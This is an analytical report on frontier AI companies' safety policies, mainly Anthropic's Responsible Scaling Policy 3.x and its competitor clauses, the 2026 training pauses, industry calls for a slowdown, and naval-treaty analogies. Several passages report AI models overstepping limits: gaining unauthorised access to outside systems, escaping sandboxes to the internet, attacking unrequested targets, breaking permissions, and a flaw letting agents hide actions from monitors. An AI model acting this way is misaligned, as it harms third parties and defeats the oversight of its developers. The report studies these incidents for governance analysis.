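Version 3.0 lists four dangers. For each, Anthropic describes what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it recommends for every frontier developer.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
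|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with level 4 security on RAND's scale |
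| Sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and the company's monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automation of research | Security projects, records of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument that users, thieves, employees and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe, even if a leading state is behind the attempt |

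Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but in the last row it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken its existing safeguards.

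Suppose Larkspur had adopted this policy before it tested Larkspur 3, the model that helps students make a pathogen. It would have had to keep or improve its existing protections against biological misuse. But attackers broke through those protections within a day, and the policy would not require the company to pause while it repaired them. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional commitments.

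Anthropic introduced two kinds of document alongside the weaker promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that danger.

If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument about marginal risk plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These duties are more specific than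 those in the 2024 note on competitors.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A, which covers three scenarios. Two of these duties apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither duty would apply to Larkspur 3, because helping a student make a pathogen does not speed up AI research in this way.

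**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon, it must have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, roughly as it recommends for the industry. It must delay development and release as needed until it has that argument. It can stop delaying sooner if it no longer believes that it has a "significant lead".

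The duty to pause can therefore end before the model is safe. Suppose Larkspur is eight months ahead and needs seven months to make its model safe. If it considers any lead above three months significant, and Harrow keeps working at full speed, the duty lapses after five months. Larkspur could then release the model unfinished, after using up most of its lead trying to fix it. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant", so another company with the same lead could set the limit at six months and stop waiting after two.

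**Competitors with strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

If several companies adopt the same rule, the word "every" means it works best when very few companies are at the frontier. Suppose five developers are level and none has adequate safeguards. If one improves, the other four still have no duty to follow, because each can point to three others that are not yet safe. Four developers must improve voluntarily before the rule obliges the fifth. With only two developers, one that improves voluntarily is enough to oblige the other.

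The **general upleveling** scenario applies when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or less. For example, a rival might have a filter that halves the number of successful attacks and costs little to run. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but it does not necessarily have to delay anything in the meantime. The scenario covers all models, and Williams and Freund welcomed it because it encourages companies to compete on safety.

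### What the text requires in four situations

Suppose Larkspur adopts Appendix A and later builds Larkspur 6, a model that can do the work of the company's entire research staff. Larkspur cannot yet show that the model would not sabotage its successor's training.

| Situation | Must Larkspur delay? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur has a clear lead | Yes, until it has a strong argument for safety or loses its significant lead | Its own plan and a Risk Report |
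| Rivals are close, and all of them are safe | Yes, until its safeguards match theirs | The same |
| Rivals are close, and one of them is unsafe | No | The same, with a fuller report and approval by the board and trust if it relies on marginal risk |
| Larkspur does not know its rivals' state | No, unless it judges that one of the first two situations applies | The same as when one rival is unsafe |

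In all four situations, Larkspur must also try to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so cheaply.

The two duties to delay apply where the selection-effect objection is weak. A company with a clear lead can pause without losing it, and a company whose rivals are all safe would not hand the lead to anyone careless by pausing. The objection is strongest when an unsafe rival is close, and in that case Appendix A leaves the company free to continue.

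That freedom makes sense in some cases, such as the earlier example in which a pause by a company only one month ahead raised the total risk. But when each company's system posed an independent danger, a pause by Larkspur lowered the total risk, however careless Harrow was. Highly capable models are likely to pose independent dangers, because a second system that sabotages its developer adds to the harm from the first. Appendix A does not distinguish between the two cases.

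Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. When one unsafe rival is close behind, Anthropic's policy relies on the company being willing to do so.

The last row of the table may matter most in practice, since developers keep their newest models and much of their security secret. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Under Appendix A, it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so poor evidence leaves it free to proceed. OpenAI's competitor clause instead keeps a safeguard in place when the evidence is poor, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before weakening the safeguard.

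Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended this choice by arguing that a company can rarely learn how well its rivals protect their models, so a duty to pause until they proved themselves safe might impose a very damaging delay that nobody thought useful. He expected little from Appendix A either way and saw it mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. He still thought such commitments could prevent a race to the bottom if all the relevant companies shared evidence of their safety, as he expected Anthropic to do.

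### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the scenarios listed. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, to improve its models' safety. Anthropic said on its policy page that it had always been free to do so and was only making this clearer. The new sentence therefore adds no duty, and Larkspur could satisfy it by seriously considering a pause and deciding against one.

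Version 3.2, later in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Under version 3.0, the company had to arrange such a review only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and is the latest in METR's list. In it, Anthropic redefined a highly capable model, and so changed when the two duties to delay apply. A model now qualifies in one of two ways:

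- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

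Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic also decided that a model would not meet the second condition if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. This leaves a gap, because if Larkspur's models did 90% of its research while a chip shortage held back the results, Larkspur might not have a highly capable model, in which case neither duty to delay would apply.

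It is unclear whether Anthropic has since crossed this threshold. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, November 2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy before its stock market listing, but does not specify which part.

### Karnofsky's grey zone

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and he began pushing for the rewrite the following month. Some forum critics thought the debate had neglected his financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, the company's president. That interest does not make his arguments wrong, but outsiders cannot check the several that rest on what he saw inside the company.

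His main argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model would give dangerous biological help. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had supported a large randomised trial. Anthropic gave a similar account and added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

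Suppose, for example, that in a small trial 5 of 20 students make a workable plan with Larkspur's model, compared with 2 of 20 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +38 points. The model may help a lot or not at all, so Larkspur can neither call it safe nor persuade a sceptical government that it is dangerous. With 200 students in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 8 and 22 points, but Larkspur might have released another model by the time the larger trial finished.

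The first frameworks were based on the assumption that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would know it had to be careful and would also have the evidence to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky thinks a company may need to be careful long before it has that evidence. He expects that a company that paused alone in the meantime would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine a future in which pausing alone would be right, but he thinks this would depend so much on the evidence and the politics that no company should promise in advance to do it.

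Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then probably have required protection against attacks by states, and Karnofsky also did not believe the company could achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". The company could have written an easier standard for its future models, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

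Karnofsky thought the prospect of such a pause also distorted the company's judgement of risk. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards would be good enough. He did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied more on subjective assessment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

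The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But in a second post under the same title, he repeated another critic's point that if a company can't trust its own measurements when a pause is at stake, that is evidence against self-governance. If so, it would be better to let someone else do the measuring, but version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky wanted more outside review but feared committing to it before Anthropic had found suitable reviewers, because a poor reviewer could do damage that the company would find hard to respond to without revealing secrets.

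The rewrite also changed the effect of uncertainty. From version 2.0 until the rewrite, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was well below a threshold, so uncertainty led to stronger safeguards, as it did in 2025. Under Appendix A, the duties to delay depend on Anthropic concluding that a model is highly capable, and the fuller Risk Report depends on a conclusion that industry-wide risk is high. If Karnofsky is right that companies will spend a long time in the grey zone, Anthropic may face neither requirement during that time. Some of the pressure he described remains, because a finding that a model is highly capable could still force a leading company to delay.

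### Why Anthropic did not use the old clause

Anthropic could have kept its promise and waited until it needed the 2024 exception for reckless rivals. Some people hoped that this would cause useful public alarm. Karnofsky thought that in the grey zone few people would react, and other developers would learn that they could drop a commitment without consequences as soon as it became inconvenient. In his view, a last-minute change would therefore look worse than an early one with reasons.

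He also had a practical objection. Until Anthropic used the exception, its staff would have had two conflicting plans, one for safeguards that would make risk very low and another for improvements they could realistically make. He thought employees would work harder towards a demanding but achievable goal.

Williams and Freund considered the same choice, in which Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option, because pausing would have left the company behind and the exception would have given it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. But version 3.0 does not remove that incentive, because a company can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small. It mainly adds scrutiny, through the fuller report and the two approvals.

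Their argument also assumes that Anthropic would not have honoured the promise. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, but acknowledged that one would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. They thought a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but still defended a release would attract much less attention.

### Was the earlier policy a promise?

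The angriest criticism was about what Anthropic had led people to believe. One forum critic recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. On this view, a company binds itself because it expects to judge worse when tempted. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board used the same image to describe what the new policy avoids.

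Anthropic's own documents encouraged the critics' reading. The changelog in the current policy still describes version 2.0 as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on such promises and that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. Others said that some people had chosen jobs partly because of the policy.

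Karnofsky agreed that the policy had given the impression of a firm commitment to pause even if competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to amend the policy and had included exceptions for reckless rivals. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made an important decision because of it. He thought people should judge the new policy on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening was dishonourable.

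The critics answered that everyone had expected amendments to bring new tests and better safeguards, not the removal of the link between a dangerous ability and a pause. One of them argued that if Anthropic could rewrite the condition for pausing whenever its leaders no longer wanted to pause, the real condition had always been whether they wanted to. A defender of the earlier policy replied that its text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the power to change the text was a separate matter. Karnofsky added that the rewrite had taken about a year of hard work, so the company could hardly change its policy at will.

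The exceptions do not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, because the 2024 note applied only when a careless rival posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that this had happened, and wrote that careless rivals had not yet put it in the position it feared. A reader of the old policy could reasonably have expected the promise to last until they did. But the policy also allowed Anthropic to amend it, and anyone who believed it could never change had overlooked this. The earlier policy was a real commitment that slowed Anthropic down when it wanted to change course, but could not prevent the change.

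### What Anthropic offered instead

Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That description fits the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic can revise, but not Appendix A, where the company states that it will delay in two scenarios.

Anthropic says it has already met one of those goals. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays for such discoveries. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it succeeded on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results on biological weapons. The early finish supports Karnofsky's belief in achievable targets. But Williams and Freund had warned that the company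 would be "grading its own homework", and Anthropic did choose the goal, run the comparison and judge the result.

They would have liked more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have required Anthropic to pause alone, so the selection-effect objection gives little reason to leave them out.

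Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. The evidence since then is mixed. In April 2026, Meta softened some of its wording but promised reports on its models, and Google DeepMind made its security recommendations stricter. It is unclear whether Anthropic influenced either company.

The two sides were closer on regulation. Williams and Freund argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Karnofsky agreed that society could not leave the matter to companies, and he thought Anthropic was more honest with regulators about this under the new policy than under the old one. Several critics wanted Anthropic to make this its main public message. They believed that political support for a slowdown depends partly on what the leading developers tell people is possible,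 and that a company cannot treat a lack of support as something it had no part in creating.

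## The pauses of 2026 as a test of the objection

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September an OpenAI research model reached the internet through a configuration error. Both companies paused part of their work in response. These pauses are some evidence of what a leading developer loses when it stops.

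### What the companies stopped

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from scored tasks. The model practises in "environments", such as a simulated computer with faulty software to repair. A capable model may look for a way out of its environment instead of doing the task.

| Company and period | What it stopped | For how long |
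|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
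| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, autumn | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |

OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had already said on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

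The 2026 pauses did not fully test the framework's strictest promise, which is to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in the same announcement that declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra therefore never had a Critical rating without safeguards that OpenAI had declared sufficient.

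Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, so the pause had probably begun by the middle of the month. Anthropic described its actions as decisions to put safety before speed and did not attribute them to either of the duties to delay in Appendix A of its policy. Before this disclosure, Anthropic had seemed to be taking a different course from OpenAI. It said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as diverging.

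OpenAI's September halt was broader. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began around 20 September. Later that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

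None of the companies cited a competitor clause to avoid or shorten a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their restarts to new monitoring and security. Neither claimed that a rival's carelessness had made its own safeguards less important.

### What rivals did in those weeks

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap". OpenAI came out of its summer pause level with its closest rival, Anthropic. Four days after the release, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place, at 53 points, on an index that combines many tests of ability, according to the index firm's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026).

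OpenAI lost the lead during its September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month Artificial Analysis ranked it first, with 58 points. The pause is very unlikely to have caused this, because it began only two days before the launch and Anthropic must have built the model well before then. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and at first restricted access to it, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more than the 11-day pause did, because it left the company without its planned October release just after Anthropic had moved ahead.

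No rival is publicly known to have sped up because OpenAI had stopped. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic revealed a model more capable than any it had released. But Anthropic revealed it in a routine risk report without launching it, and was restricting some of its own training at about the same time.

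This is a weak test of the selection-effect objection, partly because the pauses were so short. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a rival that works through a two-week pause gains about 8%, and one that works through an 11-day pause gains about 6%. Either gain would barely show on an index where a single launch can add five points. In the earlier example, where Larkspur believes it is three months ahead of Harrow, a two-week pause would raise Harrow's chance of leading from 20% to about 25%. The pause would offset that added risk if it lowered the risk from Larkspur's own leadership from 10% to about 9.3%, so someone who fully accepts the objection could still support such a pause.

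The closest rival, Anthropic, was also very different from Harrow. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had had similar incidents, paused some of the same kinds of work, and built a similar tool for catching models that try to escape. According to the objection, pausing does harm when a careless developer takes the lead, and these signs suggest that OpenAI's pauses did not give the lead to such a developer.

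The companies' motives further weaken the evidence. They were repairing their own security after public failures, and another break-in could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. A company would find it harder to pause over a test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen, when nothing had yet gone wrong.

An earlier episode at Anthropic lasted longer. In April 2026, before any of these incidents became public, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic still shared first place on the index in September. A leading developer can evidently spend a month on such repairs and keep its position, though Anthropic froze only changes to the environments,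 not training as a whole.

### What the pauses achieved

Whether the objection holds depends on how much safety a pause gains as well as on the danger of losing the lead. OpenAI reported that Astra behaved much better than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with normal safeguards switched off, Sol tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributed the improvement to several long-running projects, so the two-week pause can account for only part of it.

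The pause also failed to prevent another escape, as the research model reached the internet about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws before it resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

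The pauses therefore led to specific repairs, though the first round was not enough. The expense and delay are harder to judge. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. That estimate leaves out the value of the lost time.

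### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

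Amodei wanted slower progress, not a halt. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. No company has a lead that long, so his plan depends on rivals slowing down too. It has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
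- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and asked governments to require other companies to do the same. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

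Evaluators do not slow a company down, so Anthropic loses little of its lead by taking this step. They are useful because they make a slowdown verifiable. Under Appendix A, Anthropic is mostly free to continue when it does not know how safe its rivals are. Evaluators at every company could reduce that uncertainty if they were free to share their findings.

The other two steps need other people's consent. For the second, the law firm Holland & Knight sketches an agreement that would amount to an if-then commitment for a whole industry. If a model showed a particular ability, such as breaking into software without help, it would need certain safety certifications before its developer could continue. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

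Amodei argued that democracies should slow down by no more than the US lead over China. If they slowed by more, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" and create a serious risk to national security (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This is the selection-effect objection applied to countries instead of companies. On this reasoning, American companies can safely use the country's lead for safety work if they all slow down together. Nobody knows exactly how long that lead is, and if it is much shorter than a year, the second step alone cannot provide the time Amodei wants.

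### How the other companies replied

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

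Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise that day, and it covered the step that does not slow anyone down. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly, because Anthropic was a major customer for his data centre capacity.

Mark Zuckerberg was the exception. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position is awkward for both sides, because a large developer staying out of a joint slowdown is the danger raised in the objection, yet Meta had apparently held back a model without waiting for anyone else.

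Many employees already favoured coordination. In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by staff at AI companies, had asked for more coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. This request avoids the selection effect, whereas a demand that their own employer stop alone would not.

The critics focused on Anthropic's position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was pushing companies towards recklessness, but noted that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserves the current order would benefit the leader most. That does not explain why Altman and Musk joined Amodei in supporting one, unless they expected little to come of it.

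David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour large companies. He also argued that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up. Under these two arguments, a company would have to pause alone to show that it was sincere, but doing so would expose it to the charge of helping China.

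### The antitrust problem

Amodei's second step soon ran into the antitrust problem that Felstead had described. Amodei had acknowledged in the essay that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and he mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. Altman disagreed about the urgency, writing in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on shared confidence in safety.

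Within eight days of the essay's publication, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about waivers and Altman's reply. They argue that the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that by late October SpaceXAI was trying to move its part of the dispute from court to arbitration, and the plaintiffs were asking the judge to refuse.

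The plaintiffs may well lose. They need to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day may not amount to one. The suit could still make companies wary of discussing pauses in public. A court might see a company's clause promising to pause if its rivals do as an offer, and the rivals' matching promises as acceptance.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from joint spending on safety research by companies that set their own timelines. The firm considers the joint research safer, and an existing law on cooperative research partially protects it. A company that follows this advice will decide alone whether to pause, which is when the selection-effect objection applies.

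Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were protecting themselves from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with concerns.

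Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, since an exemption that let a few leaders limit output could also let them keep prices high. The legal room Woodward described is also narrower than it sounds. A 2014 government statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement may not cover agreements on development pace or release dates. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, warning other developers would therefore be much safer legally than the joint pause meant to follow.

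### From October to December

OpenAI had set out a stricter rule for itself shortly before it resumed training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The rule as stated makes no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work towards, and it was still writing the framework to formalise the practice.

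Anthropic then also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, so the delay held back the next generation of models, not only repairs to existing ones. At the four-month doubling rate, a rival that kept working during those six weeks would increase the length of task its models could complete by about 27%. Anthropic accepted that disadvantage even though no law or agreement bound its competitors. Unlike the summer halts, this delay came after Anthropic had taken the lead on the index, when it had more time to spare.

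On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay. He asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and government power to block training or releases. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Each company would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

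Both proposals depend on rules that bind everyone, and by early December Congress had passed none. The leading companies had only a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Sacks objected that large companies could afford the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but businesses that build many small models could not. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would address much of that objection, though safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download.

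The wait Amodei suggested is longer than Anthropic's six-week delay and at least four times as long as either of OpenAI's training pauses. Even 90 days would cover only a small part of the year or two he had said would make a large difference, unless companies had to repeat the wait for each new generation of models.

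## Escape clauses in naval and trade treaties

No AI company has publicly invoked a competitor clause, so nobody knows how one would work under pressure. Governments have long used similar clauses. The naval treaties of the 1930s let members exceed agreed limits if a country outside the treaty did, and world trade rules let a government restrict imports for a time if it gives something up in return. This report makes the comparison with AI companies itself; it is not a finding from research on these treaties.

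### The first escalator clause

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Under Article 21, known as the escalator clause, any of the three could exceed its limits if it believed that new ships built by a country not bound by the limits affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add ships in proportion.

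Britain invoked it in July 1936, which Time put down to Hitler's building of a navy that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden. When Britain used the clause to keep five cruisers, Japan responded by keeping one old cruiser of 3,120 tons, as its ambassador, Saito, in *500.A15A3/1864*, informed Washington. (The US State Department published its diplomatic papers under file numbers, which serve here as titles.)

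These were small, open departures, and the members sometimes encouraged each other to make them. According to the State Department's *500.A15A3/1777*, the United States preferred that Britain invoke Article 21 for its extra destroyers rather than negotiate a friendly settlement, and suggested that Japan use the clause to keep some ageing submarines. By then, the members seem to have treated the clause partly as a convenient procedure and not only as a response to a threat.

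### Five ways out of the 1936 treaty

Japan left the talks on a replacement, and on 25 March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without it. They no longer limited the number of ships, only their size and guns. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns. The treaty was due to last until the end of 1942, but the full text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains five provisions for loosening its terms:

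| Article | Condition | What a member could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty fails to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Fit 16-inch guns |
| 6 | Another power's cruisers affect the member's security | Build larger cruisers, after notifying the others |
| 24 | The member is at war | Suspend any or all of its obligations |
| 25 | An outsider authorises, builds or buys a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns until the treaty ends |
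| 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects the member's security | Change its building programme for the current year |

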